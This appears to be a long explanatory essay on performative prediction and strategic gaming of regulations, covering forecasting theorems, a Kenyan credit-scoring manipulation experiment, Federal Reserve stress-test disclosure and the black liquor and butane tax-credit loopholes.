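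Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a stable forecast can differ from an optimal one. To take illustrative figures, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecast above 50% raises that chance by a fifth of the excess. A forecast of 75% is stable because it raises the chance by 5 points, to exactly 75%. But a forecast of about 83% is optimal, in that it has the lowest expected squared error. The true chance is then only about 77%, so the forecast is too high, but it has made the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

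Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering risk "learning" and "steering". Regulators can also steer. With $b$ at 1.5, a forecast of 40% and the auditors it justifies cut use of the exemption to zero. The forecast is then 40 points too high, but a regulator who dislikes the exemption may welcome the result.

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues is about retraining, the machine-learning version of re-forecasting. It converges to a single stable model if

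$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's slope can change as the model or the data change. For the squared error of a single forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below 1. In the exemption example $\varepsilon$ equals $b$, which is why the forecasts settled when $b$ was 0.5 but not when it was 1.5. The all-or-none case, which is essentially one of the paper's counterexamples, has no stable forecast. Its optimal forecast is 50%, because every other forecast has a larger squared error.

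### Strong reactions

The theorem covers weak reactions, and much of the work since has been about strong ones. In January 2026, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that soon after the reaction passes the threshold, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is true even with squared error and a linear response. The more precision the forecaster wants, the closer to the threshold the problem becomes this hard.

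But finding the 24% took one line of algebra. The problem becomes hard when many linked quantities must be forecast at once, each with limits such as 0 and 100%, and the proof concerns the worst cases. A regulator with one exemption can ignore this difficulty, but a ministry forecasting how hundreds of kinds of firm will move among hundreds of exemptions can't assume that more computing power will find a set of forecasts that all come true.

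Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast, like the 0.6 in the exemption example, and that the rest is proportional to it. Modellers often penalise large predictions to keep a model from fitting noise. Hardt shows that a big enough penalty also makes retraining converge, however strong the reaction, though not to the correct forecast. With $b$ at 1.5 and a penalty weight of 1, re-forecasting settles at about 17%, and the true share is then 34%. But anyone who knows $b$ can convert the 17% into the correct 24%.

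Hardt also shows how to find $b$ from only two rounds. In the table, the forecast fell by 2.5 points, from 25% to 22.5%, and then rose by 3.75 points. The second change is −1.5 times the first, so $b$ is 1.5. The regulator can then calculate the correct forecast after two misses, even if its forecasts never converge.

This method requires a linear response that stays the same in both rounds. If the response shifts between rounds, Hardt notes, the ratio of the changes no longer isolates the strength of the reaction. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study one plausible reason for such a shift, that some groups get the information and resources to respond sooner than others. Large firms with tax departments might react to a forecast in the first year and small firms in the third. A regulator who measured $b$ early would then underestimate it.

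Randomising is a different remedy, for cut-offs. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, even among occasions when the forecasts were nearly the same, however sharply the response jumps. Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for stability. If a learning method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, then picking at random among the models it has produced is stable, whatever the response.

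In the all-or-none case, the regulator could publish 50% half the time and slightly under 50% the other half. The average forecast and the average share would both be about 50%, but every individual forecast would be wrong by 50 points. Perdomo acknowledges this weakness with an example in which an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast, for forecasts up to 50%, and one point less often for forecasts above that. Randomising around 50% passes the tests but predicts no better than a coin toss, while always forecasting zero would fail them but be right 99% of the time. A finance ministry also has little use for a randomised forecast, because it has to put one number in its budget.

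Several agencies may also forecast at once. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) collects the effects of each forecaster on every other in a "reflexivity matrix". Suppose that each one-point change in a tax office's forecast moves the figure a bank regulator is trying to predict by 1.5 points, and each one-point change in the regulator's forecast moves the tax office's figure by 0.5. An error that passes through both comes back at 0.75 of its original size, so the forecasts settle. If the 0.5 were 0.8, the error would come back at 1.2 times its original size and could keep growing. The general condition for stability is that the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor per round, is below 1. In this example neither agency's forecast directly affects its own figure, so an agency that tested only for that effect would find no problem even in the unstable case.

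### What the forecaster has to know

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster must know how people will respond in order to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know every equation, including the extent to which people will believe the forecast. If firms only half believe that the auditors will come, $b$ might fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the correct forecast would rise from 40% to 48%.

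Even the direction of the response can be unclear. A forecast of heavy use might deter firms from using the exemption, or it might alert firms that hadn't noticed it. If the second effect is larger and $b$ is −0.2, the correct forecast is 75%. Election researchers have had decades of data on a similar question, whether voters flock to the leader or rally to the underdog, but *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that it "continues to be disputed".

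More than one forecast could also prove correct. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If firms are trackers, because each thinks an exemption is safe when many others use it, then a forecast of 10% use and a forecast of 80% use might each come true if firms believed it. Success would then depend more on the forecaster's credibility than on its insight, so a correct forecast would be poor evidence that it understood the firms.

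The theorem has limits beyond the all-or-none case. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied public forecasts in markets where people trade under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

A modeller can use a simulation to search for a fixed point before anybody publishes a forecast. The modeller gives the simulated firms a candidate forecast and the enforcement that goes with it, then tries other candidates until the forecast matches the share of firms that use the exemption. A simulation that leaves out the forecast and the auditors returns 60%, and if the regulator publishes 60% when $b$ is 0.5, the true share will be 30%. The search also relies on the simulated firms reacting as strongly as real ones. If their $b$ is 1 and the real one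 is 1.5, the search will produce a forecast of 30%, but only 15% of real firms will use the exemption.

Data about real reactions can mislead too. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider forecasts that affect the sample a model learns from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the forecast while the population does the opposite. This could happen if a regulator tested a forecast on volunteers in a pilot scheme, who might be unusually keen to cooperate. They also identify a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

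Performative prediction takes people's response to a forecast as given. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts this with strategic classification, which derives the response from what people want. A forecaster who treats the response as a fixed curve doesn't have to explain it, but the Lucas critique applies again, because $b$ may change when the penalty for misusing the exemption changes.

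### Forecasts that nobody publishes

A secret forecast can still change what it forecasts if someone acts on it. Grunberg and Modigliani treated secret forecasts, which they called private, as having no effect on events. But in the exemption example, firms don't need to read the forecast, because they can see the auditors. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, though the applicant may never learn of the prediction. A government that simulates a draft rule usually means to act on the result, so its forecast can also affect events even if it stays secret.

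The regulator can remove this part of the loop by choosing the enforcement first and then forecasting what firms will do under it. In the all-or-none case, the forecast is 0% with auditors and 100% without them, and both are correct. No forecast could be correct before because the decision to send auditors depended on the forecast. If firms also react to reading the forecast, that part of the loop remains, but keeping the forecast secret does help with that part.

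Drafters who act on a forecast also make it harder to check. Suppose an AI model warns that 70% of firms will use a loophole, the drafters patch it, and nobody uses it. The model may have been right about the original draft, but nobody can confirm it. If the model had predicted 2%, the drafters would probably have left the loophole open and could then have seen how many firms used it. A model's record in use will therefore include the loopholes it underrated and leave out most of the serious ones it caught.

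## Predicting a party that reasons about the regulator

In the exemption example, a single number, $b$, described the firms' whole reaction, and the regulator could measure it only by publishing forecasts and watching what happened. Strategic classification instead derives the reaction from what the firms want and what each move would cost them, so a forecaster can predict it before publishing anything. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" then adapts to it.

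### The best response to a published rule

The rule $f$ takes a party's observable features $x$, such as exam marks or debts, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A party that has read the rule can change its features from $x$ to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$. It chooses the $x'$ that maximises

$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

so it moves only if moving turns a fail into a pass and costs less than the pass is worth. (Hardt and colleagues score outcomes as +1 and −1, which makes passing worth 2, but the reasoning is the same.) The Jury wants to pass the parties that deserved it on their original features. As an example, Hardt and colleagues imagine a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well, and favours them in admissions. Parents respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

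Suppose a regulator licenses firms by a safety score between 0 and 1, and firms with a true score of 0.5 or above deserve a licence. A licence is worth 1 to every firm, and inflating a score costs 5 times the amount added, so no firm will add more than 0.2. If the cut-off is 0.5, every firm with a true score of 0.3 or above gets a licence. If the cut-off is 0.7, a firm at 0.5 would break even by inflating its score to 0.7, and we assume it does so, but a firm at 0.49 would lose money. With a cut-off of 0.7, therefore, the firms that get licences are exactly those that deserve them.

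It is exactly right only if the regulator knows the cost of inflating a score:

| True cost per unit | Largest move | Who passes at a cut-off of 0.5 | Who passes at a cut-off of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 and above | 0.6 and above |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 and above | 0.5 and above |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 and above | 0.3 and above |

If the regulator believes the cost is 5 when it is really 2.5, a fifth of all firms get licences they don't deserve. Even this poor estimate is better than ignoring gaming and leaving the cut-off at 0.5, which would wrongly license two-fifths of all firms.

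Even the correct cut-off is wasteful. Firms between 0.5 and 0.7 deserve a licence but have to inflate their scores to get it, spending half its value on average. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) calls such spending by deserving parties the "cost of strategy".

A regulator using a single score only has to choose a cut-off, but one using many features has to decide which combinations to accept, and each combination also lets in every undeserving firm that can cheaply fake it. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a move is roughly the difference between two price tags. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so under the usual assumptions of computer science, no efficient method works in every case. Anagnostides and colleagues have since shown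 that it is hard, in a similar sense, to find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve. Both results concern worst cases. A more common problem is not knowing the costs, which the basic model leaves out by assuming that both players know $c$.

### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured the costs of gaming by paying people to do it. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants on how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned to manipulate the scores. The researchers built a similar app with a research centre in Nairobi. It recorded when people called, texted and so on, and 1,557 people installed it. Financial regulations prevented them from lending, so the app paid people for using their phones like a particular type of person, such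 as a high earner.

In some weeks the app rewarded no particular behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others it paid randomly chosen people for one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text they sent, up to 250 shillings. Each extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. Each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The researchers also ran focus groups on how best to manipulate each behaviour and passed the tips on, to imitate what people would eventually work out for themselves.

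They then wrote two rules for each target. The standard rule best fitted the weeks without rewards. The "strategy-robust" rule would fit best after people had changed their behaviour as far as the measured costs made worthwhile. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents per outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents per outgoing text, because high earners call more and text less. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the penalty for texts to 0.11 cents, since anyone can send fewer texts.

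In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week by looking like the target. The researchers randomly assigned one of the two rules and either kept it secret or showed the person the formula, with a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
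| All targets, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |
| Income only, rule secret | $3.24 | $3.23 |
| Income only, rule disclosed | $3.87 | $3.66 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised the error by about 8%. Björkegren and colleagues treat the 8% figure as an upper limit on the increase in error from disclosure, because a secret rule may leak and then perform worse.

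The model of gaming correctly predicted that the robust rule would do better under disclosure, but it was less reliable about amounts. It predicted that disclosure would add at most $0.15 to the error across all targets, but the measured increase was $0.31. For income, it predicted that the robust rule would beat the standard one by $0.83, but the actual margin was $0.21. The income comparison rests on only 165 person-weeks, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. Even the best rule's typical error was about as large as the average payment of around $3. The experiment is good evidence that designers can measure gaming and allow for it, but weak evidence about how much this would help elsewhere.

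It also depended on a lot of prior knowledge. The researchers knew everyone's true income from a survey, had a complete list of the behaviours that could affect the score, and could pay people to change each one. Most regulators have none of this. A participant who lent their phone to a richer friend for the week would have changed every behaviour at once, and rewards for changing single behaviours would not have measured how hard that was.

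People also differed in how easily they could game. The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. With differences like this, the licensing regulator would misjudge some firms if it had to use one cut-off for all, even if it knew every firm's cost. If half the firms pay 5 per unit and half pay 2.5, a cut-off of 0.7 licenses undeserving firms that pay 2.5, and any higher cut-off fails deserving firms that pay 5.

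A regulator that can't pay firms to exploit a draft rule could ask specialists to estimate the cost of faking each feature. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, on how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones but were too low. A drafter could therefore use such estimates to identify the features that are easiest to fake, but might overcorrect. A licensing regulator that guessed a cost of 2.5 when the true cost was 5 would set the cut-off at 0.9 and fail every deserving firm between 0.5 and 0.7.

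### Holmes, Moriarty and the tax office

A firm that faces a published rule can read it and work out its best move without guessing what the regulator will do. A regulator who knows the firm's costs can work out the same move. Enforcement is often less open, though. Tax offices don't announce whose accounts they will check, so the best choice for the taxpayer and the tax office depends on what each expects the other to do.

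Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who thought forecasting impossible, illustrated this problem with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover, and his enemy Moriarty is following. Holmes can stay on to Dover or get off at Canterbury, and he survives if Moriarty goes to the other station. If Holmes expects Moriarty at Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and stop at Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on. Moriarty can work that out too, so the reasoning never ends, however clever the two men are.

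Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later resolved this with mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the opponent nothing to exploit. Suppose a company can hide profit in payments to a foreign subsidiary, which saves $3 million in tax, or in exaggerated expenses, which saves $1 million. The tax office can check only one, and the company saves nothing if the office checks the one it used. If the company always used the subsidiary, the tax office would always check it. The company does best to choose at random, using the subsidiary 25% of the time and expenses 75% of the time. The tax office then loses $750,000 on average whichever it checks. The tax office should check the subsidiary 75% of the time, so that the company saves no more on average with one method than with the other.

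A forecaster who knows all this can put the chance that the profit is in the subsidiary at 25%. No simulation can do better, because the company doesn't know its own choice until it has drawn at random. But if 1,000 companies draw independently, about 250 will use a subsidiary, and the number will rarely be off by more than 30. Sizing can therefore succeed even when nobody can predict what a particular company will do.

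### What Foster and Young proved

The 25% forecast required knowing what each scheme was worth to the company. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked whether players who lack this information can learn to predict each other from experience. In their example, A and B each show heads or tails once a day, and A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. When the prize is always a dollar, the solution is for both to play heads half the time, so each can predict the other's odds. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the coins show, so neither player knows how much the other values each prize.

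Their argument, in its simplest form, has five steps:

1. If A's forecast makes one side of the coin look better, A will certainly play that side.
2. If B predicts well, B will see this coming and respond, and the response will make A's forecast wrong.
3. So the two can both predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random.
4. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when the two sides look exactly equally good.
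5. A player's tastes could take any value in a range, but after any number of days there are only finitely many forecasts that the player could have reached. An exact tie therefore has probability zero.

The full theorem covers players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict. According to the abstract, the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong for "a positive fraction of the time", so experience doesn't eliminate the errors.

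The theorem applies only partly to regulators. It assumes that the players are almost pure opponents, so that one's gain is nearly the other's loss. That roughly describes a tax office and an evader, but a safety regulator and a safe firm both gain when the firm gets its licence. Foster and Young extend the result to other games, but there they prove only that failure has some chance of happening. The theorem also assumes that the players always take the better option, however small its advantage. Most important, it assumes that they learn only by watching each other's moves, whereas a regulator can also demand documents, interview employees, or measure costs as the Kenyan researchers did.

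The theorem also does not rule out forecasts of averages. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still see regular patterns, and that under some simple learning rules, the long-run averages in games like this settle at the mixed-strategy odds. The average may be enough for an agency that wants to know how much revenue it will lose next year.

### Should the Federal Reserve publish its stress-test models?

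A regulator can avoid the guessing game by publishing a rule and sticking to it, but this also gives every party an exact target. The US Federal Reserve has argued over this choice for years. Each year it estimates how much capital every large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and uses the estimate to set the bank's "stress capital buffer", extra capital it must hold against losses. Banks knew the recession scenario but not the full details of the models used to estimate their losses.

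The case for keeping the models secret is that banks would game them. Suppose a model assumes that one kind of loan would lose 6% in the recession and another kind 3%, when both would really lose 6%. A bank that has read the model can move $10 billion from the first kind into the second. This lowers its measured losses by $300 million and reduces the capital it has to hold, but makes it no safer. Other banks that read the model have a reason to buy the same loans, so one mistake in it could become a weakness across the whole system. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that critics of disclosure raised the danger of gamesmanship.

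Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a lasting solution because rules leak and outsiders can often reconstruct them from the results, which banks see every year. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also make behaviour harder to forecast, because people respond to what they think the rule is. Suppose the licensing regulator keeps its 0.7 cut-off secret and firms believe it is 0.6. Firms between 0.4 and 0.6 inflate their scores to 0.6, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 do nothing. Both groups fail, so every deserving firm below 0.7 misses out on a licence.

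The banks' main complaint was unfairness. Industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued in December 2024, complaining, according to Hintze (2026), that opaque models led to volatile and sometimes unjust results. Hintze also reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expects disclosure to improve fairness, effectiveness and market discipline. Outsiders can also find errors in a published model, but a bank gains by pointing out a loss rate that is too high and loses by pointing out a 3% rate that should be 6%.

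In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on its stress test models. The documentation covers equations, variables and assumptions, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The Fed also froze the banks' capital buffers through 2027 so that it could base new ones on models revised after the comments (FindKnowDo, *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*). The freeze left little at stake in the June 2026 test, in which the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since a 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

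The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest account. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 the Fed will base each buffer on the average of a bank's last two tests, which should help halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks, and the worse result will count. Michael Barr, who voted against the rules, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the tests to set capital requirements and instead use them to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

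The Kenyan results suggest that the harm from publishing the Fed's models depends heavily on how the Fed built them. Disclosure did the most damage to a rule whose designers had ignored gaming, and the Fed used its models for years assuming that banks couldn't inspect them. Using the worse of two shocks should help, because a portfolio built to do well in one may do badly in the other. Averaging two years of results will make buffers steadier, but a bank that games both tests will still get a smaller buffer. Banks also have far more to gain than phone users in Nairobi and employ people to find such gains, so the 8% figure may be much too low for them.

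Björkegren and colleagues note that a regulator can use their method to estimate what it would lose by revealing a rule before it does so, which matters because it can't take the information back. The Fed has already published its models, and evidence on whether banks game them will take time, since the frozen buffers have given banks little reason to. One warning sign would be banks buying more of the assets for which the Fed's models show smaller losses than the banks' own models do.

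### When both sides use AI

A bank with the Fed's equations can search for its best response with ordinary optimisation software. Language models matter more for rules written in words, and for people who can't afford an adviser. If cheap advice halved the cost of inflating a safety score, from 5 to 2.5, the licensing regulator's previously correct cut-off would start letting in everyone above 0.3.

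Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether strategic classification still predicts behaviour when people take advice from AI. They used real data on hiring, personal income, law school, loans and public assistance, and trained a simple scoring rule for each. They then simulated 1,000 people per setting in two ways. In the theoretical version, people weighed the rule's rewards against the effort of changing each feature. In the other, they described themselves to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 and followed its advice on how to divide their effort. The models did not see the rule. The table gives the average rise in people's scores, which run from 0 to 1:

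| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The advice can lead to higher scores than the theory predicts because it sometimes takes more effort than the higher score is worth. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for AI-advised behaviour on average. That is fair for most of the settings, but the loan setting reveals the most about gaming. The loan rule had a quirk that rewarded people for having more property loans, and the theoretical applicants put most of their effort there, even lowering their monthly income slightly. GPT-5 gave sensible advice, such as reducing debt and earning more, which barely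 raised the score. An adviser that can't see a rule will miss quirks like this, and loopholes are often such quirks. When the weak point was obvious, as in public assistance, all three models found it and advised people to lower their income.

Firms bound by a published rule can give it to the model. Xie and colleagues did not test this, so their study is more informative about secret rules than about published ones. It also had no human participants, and all three models it used are now well behind the best available.

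If thousands of firms ask the same few models what to do, their responses might become more alike, and a regulator could predict them by asking the same models. In the study, the models' advice varied more from person to person than the theory's did, but this is weak evidence against the idea, because with a simple scoring rule the theory gives everyone identical advice. A fair comparison would be with people who had no AI adviser. Differences between models are a more serious problem. GPT-4.1 advised law school applicants to split their effort fairly evenly between the entrance test and grades, while GPT-5 advised them to put nearly all of it into the test. A regulator would have to know which model firms were using, and a rule may stay in force through many generations of models. Firms would also tell the model about contracts and accounts that the regulator has never seen.

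Uniform behaviour can make forecasting harder. The forecast of 250 companies in 1,000 worked because each company made its own random draw. If all 1,000 followed one adviser that made one draw for all of them, the number using a subsidiary would be either zero or 1,000. A forecast of 250 would still be right on average, but it would be off by 250 or 750 companies in any given year.

AI weakens one argument for pessimism, which is that a single regulator searches for loopholes before a rule takes effect, while thousands of parties search afterwards. Suppose each search has a 0.5% chance of finding a certain loophole. A regulator that runs 100 searches has about a 39% chance of finding it, but if 2,000 firms run one search each, at least one will almost certainly find it. The argument was strong when every search meant paying a lawyer, but with AI a regulator can run 2,000 searches too. The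 regulator also needs to find a loophole only once to close it for everybody, whereas a firm that finds one may keep it to itself.

A regulator that runs one model 2,000 times gets fewer than 2,000 independent searches, because the model tends to return to the same ideas. If a loophole depends on a clause in a company's private contracts, a regulator that hasn't seen the clause may never find it, however many searches it runs. Firms can also try a scheme, see whether the regulator objects, and adjust it. They can search the rule again each time a better model comes out, while a regulator that stops searching when the rule takes effect will have used only the models available by then.

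## Strategies that nobody put in the model

In the licensing and tax-office examples, the regulator knew every move open to the other side. Real firms also make moves that no forecaster had on the list, and there is a simple argument that a simulation has to miss them:

1. A simulation evaluates only the actions it can represent.
2. Some profitable responses combine legal, technical and financial facts that the simulation's builders never connected.
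3. The builders therefore left those responses out of the action set.
4. So the forecast leaves them out too, however well the builders estimated everything else.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but a modeller can soften it in two ways. One is to add a margin for surprises based on how far past forecasts fell short, which is roughly what Ben did for the city. The other is to use language-model agents, which propose actions in free text. But the simulation also has to calculate what each action earns. Suppose an agent playing a paper mill proposes adding diesel to its boiler fuel. If the tax calculation has no entry for boiler fuel, the action earns nothing and the agent drops it.

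### Black liquor

The second premise is empirical, and the best-known evidence for it comes from an American fuel subsidy. In 2005 Congress created a tax credit to encourage cleaner motor fuels. A firm that blended an alternative fuel with a conventional one, such as diesel, could claim 50 cents for each gallon of alternative fuel in the blend. The Associated Press reported in 2009 that the credit had been projected to cost $61 million a year.

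Pulping wood leaves paper mills with an energy-rich liquid called black liquor. They have burned it for power since the 1930s, according to IISD's *U.S. renewable energy tax credit pays pulp and paper mills*. In late 2008 some paper companies began adding a little diesel to it, which made it a blend. Industry representatives told the Associated Press that 0.1% was enough. At that rate, 1,000 gallons of blend contain 999 gallons of black liquor and one gallon of diesel. The mill collects a $499.50 tax credit for adding a few dollars' worth of diesel to fuel it would have burned anyway.

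The credit covered fuel burned outside vehicles, so fuel burned in a mill's boiler qualified. The Tax Adviser's *IRS Offers Guidance on Accounting for Black Liquor Credit Repayments* (2013) explains that a firm first set the credit against any fuel tax it owed, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then paid out the rest. A mill that owed no fuel tax could therefore collect the whole amount in cash.

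The 2005 law also left the definition of the fuel unclear. It covered "liquid hydrocarbons from biomass", which might or might not have included fuels containing anything besides hydrogen and carbon. *Description of the Tax Technical Corrections Act of 2007* (2007), by the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff estimate the cost of tax bills for Congress, explains that fish oil was supposed to qualify. The act therefore changed the wording to "liquid fuel" when it became law that December. Black liquor is a quarter inorganic matter by weight, so the old wording might well have excluded it. If so, a correction meant for fish oil also made the paper industry's fuel eligible. This is an inference, and accounts differ on which law made black liquor eligible. *Energy Tax Policy* (Sherlock and Marples, 2010), a report for Congress, traces its eligibility to the 2005 law, while the Associated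 Press attributes it to a 2007 law.

### What it cost

Published totals for the black liquor payments range from $2.5 billion to about $9 billion, mainly because they cover different periods and companies:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $61 million a year | Projection made before paper companies applied |
| $3.3 billion | Joint Committee's preliminary estimate, spring 2009 |
| Over $2.5 billion | Actual claims in the first half of 2009, mostly from paper companies |
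| $6.5 billion | Credits reported by 21 listed companies |
| About $9 billion | The same, plus an estimate for private companies |

The last two figures come from Natural Resources Canada's *U.S. tax credits continue to pay out* (2013), a tally based on the companies' accounts. The $6.5 billion figure is firmer, but about $9 billion is the best estimate of the total. At 50 cents a gallon, $9 billion corresponds to about 18 billion gallons of fuel, while the original projection implied 122 million. Adding even a generous 50% margin for surprises would have raised the forecast only from $61 million to about $92 million.

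Estimates of the cost were still too low after everyone knew about the strategy. The Joint Committee's estimate of $3.3 billion was little more than a third of the eventual total. Analysts at Deutsche Bank expected International Paper, the largest claimant, to receive up to $1.27 billion, and it received $2.1 billion. According to the trade blog Dead Tree Edition (2009), one reason was that mills were running at full capacity, partly to earn the subsidy. The research firm ERA had forecast $6.6 billion on the assumption that they would run at 85%, and it raised its forecast to $8.5 billion when they ran at more. Some mills also seemed to be getting more black liquor than usual out of their wood.

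In June 2009 the Senate Finance Committee published a proposed patch that excluded any fuel derived from making paper or pulp. The credit for liquid fuel from biomass expired at the end of the year. In July 2010 IRS lawyers concluded that black liquor made in 2009 also qualified for a different credit, for biofuel made from plant fibre, worth $1.01 a gallon. A company couldn't claim both for the same gallon, but it could repay the 50 cents and take the $1.01 instead. Natural Resources Canada found that by 2013, 12 listed companies had gained about $800 million more this way. Checking what was already known about the fuel against the neighbouring provisions would have been enough to foresee this second claim.

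### Butane and motorboats

The same credit led to a larger claim a decade later. According to Roll Call's *Oil companies press legal challenge to butane tax credit denial* (2020), the 2005 law listed "liquefied petroleum gas" as an alternative fuel but didn't define it. The term usually includes butane, which refiners have added to gasoline for most of a century. If butane counted as an alternative fuel, ordinary gasoline was a blend of a conventional fuel and an alternative one, and refiners could claim 50 cents for every gallon of butane in it.

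Refiners took more than a decade to notice that they might be able to claim the alternative fuel credits, and then began amending old tax returns. In February 2018 the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that extending the credits for a year would cost $555 million. By November its estimate was $7.1 billion. A year later the committee's chief of staff put the refunds at stake for 2013 to 2017 at $49.9 billion, from 45 filers.

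The government has not paid anything like that. The IRS ruled in January 2018 that gasoline mixed with butane doesn't qualify, since butane is already a taxable fuel. The taxpayer had a respectable argument, according to EY's *IRS rules gasoline-butane mixture does not qualify for alternative fuel mixture credit* (2018), because an IRS publication listed butane as a liquefied petroleum gas. Hani, Feinberg and Howlett, who are lawyers for refiners, argue in *The IRS Is Wrong* that a substance can be both a taxable fuel and an alternative fuel. In December 2019 Congress barred payment of claims filed after the ruling, which left $8.4 billion in dispute. Two courts then rejected butane claims, one by two votes to one (RSM US, 2022). Another court did the same in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Upholds IRS’s Interpretation in Butane-Gasoline Fuel Credit Dispute*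 (2026).

If those courts are right, butane never satisfied the law's wording and so was never a loophole. A forecaster in 2005 would still have wanted to know about it, because the $49.9 billion comes to about $10 billion a year. Even a 10% chance that judges would accept the claim adds an expected $1 billion a year, nearly twice the $555 million estimate. Senator Charles Grassley, who helped write the credit, said that with butane included the official cost would have been "so large that its passage wouldn't have been feasible". He had an interest in denying that Congress meant to subsidise gasoline, but these figures support his point about the cost.

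A third claim is now in dispute. In August 2026 a group of Democratic senators asked a Treasury watchdog to investigate whether the IRS had let tankers carrying liquefied natural gas claim the credit as "motorboats", a term the tax code doesn't define. The senators cite shipping regulations under which a motorboat is at most 65 feet long, while these tankers are typically 1,000 feet or more. They also cited a news report of a $370 million tax break for one company, Cheniere Energy, according to Thomson Reuters' *Senators raise concerns about potential misuse of alternative fuel excise tax credit*. Many of the tankers burn gas that boils off from their cargo, and the senators argue that the ships would do so without a credit.

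### What a model would have needed

A simulation would have needed the following to produce the first two claims:

| | Black liquor | Butane |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Paper mills | Refiners |
| Technical fact | Mills burn billions of gallons of it | All gasoline sold in the US contains some |
| Legal reading | It is a liquid fuel from biomass, and boilers count | It is a liquefied petroleum gas, despite being taxable |
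| Action | Add a little diesel | Amend old tax returns |
| Who must agree | The IRS | The IRS or the courts |

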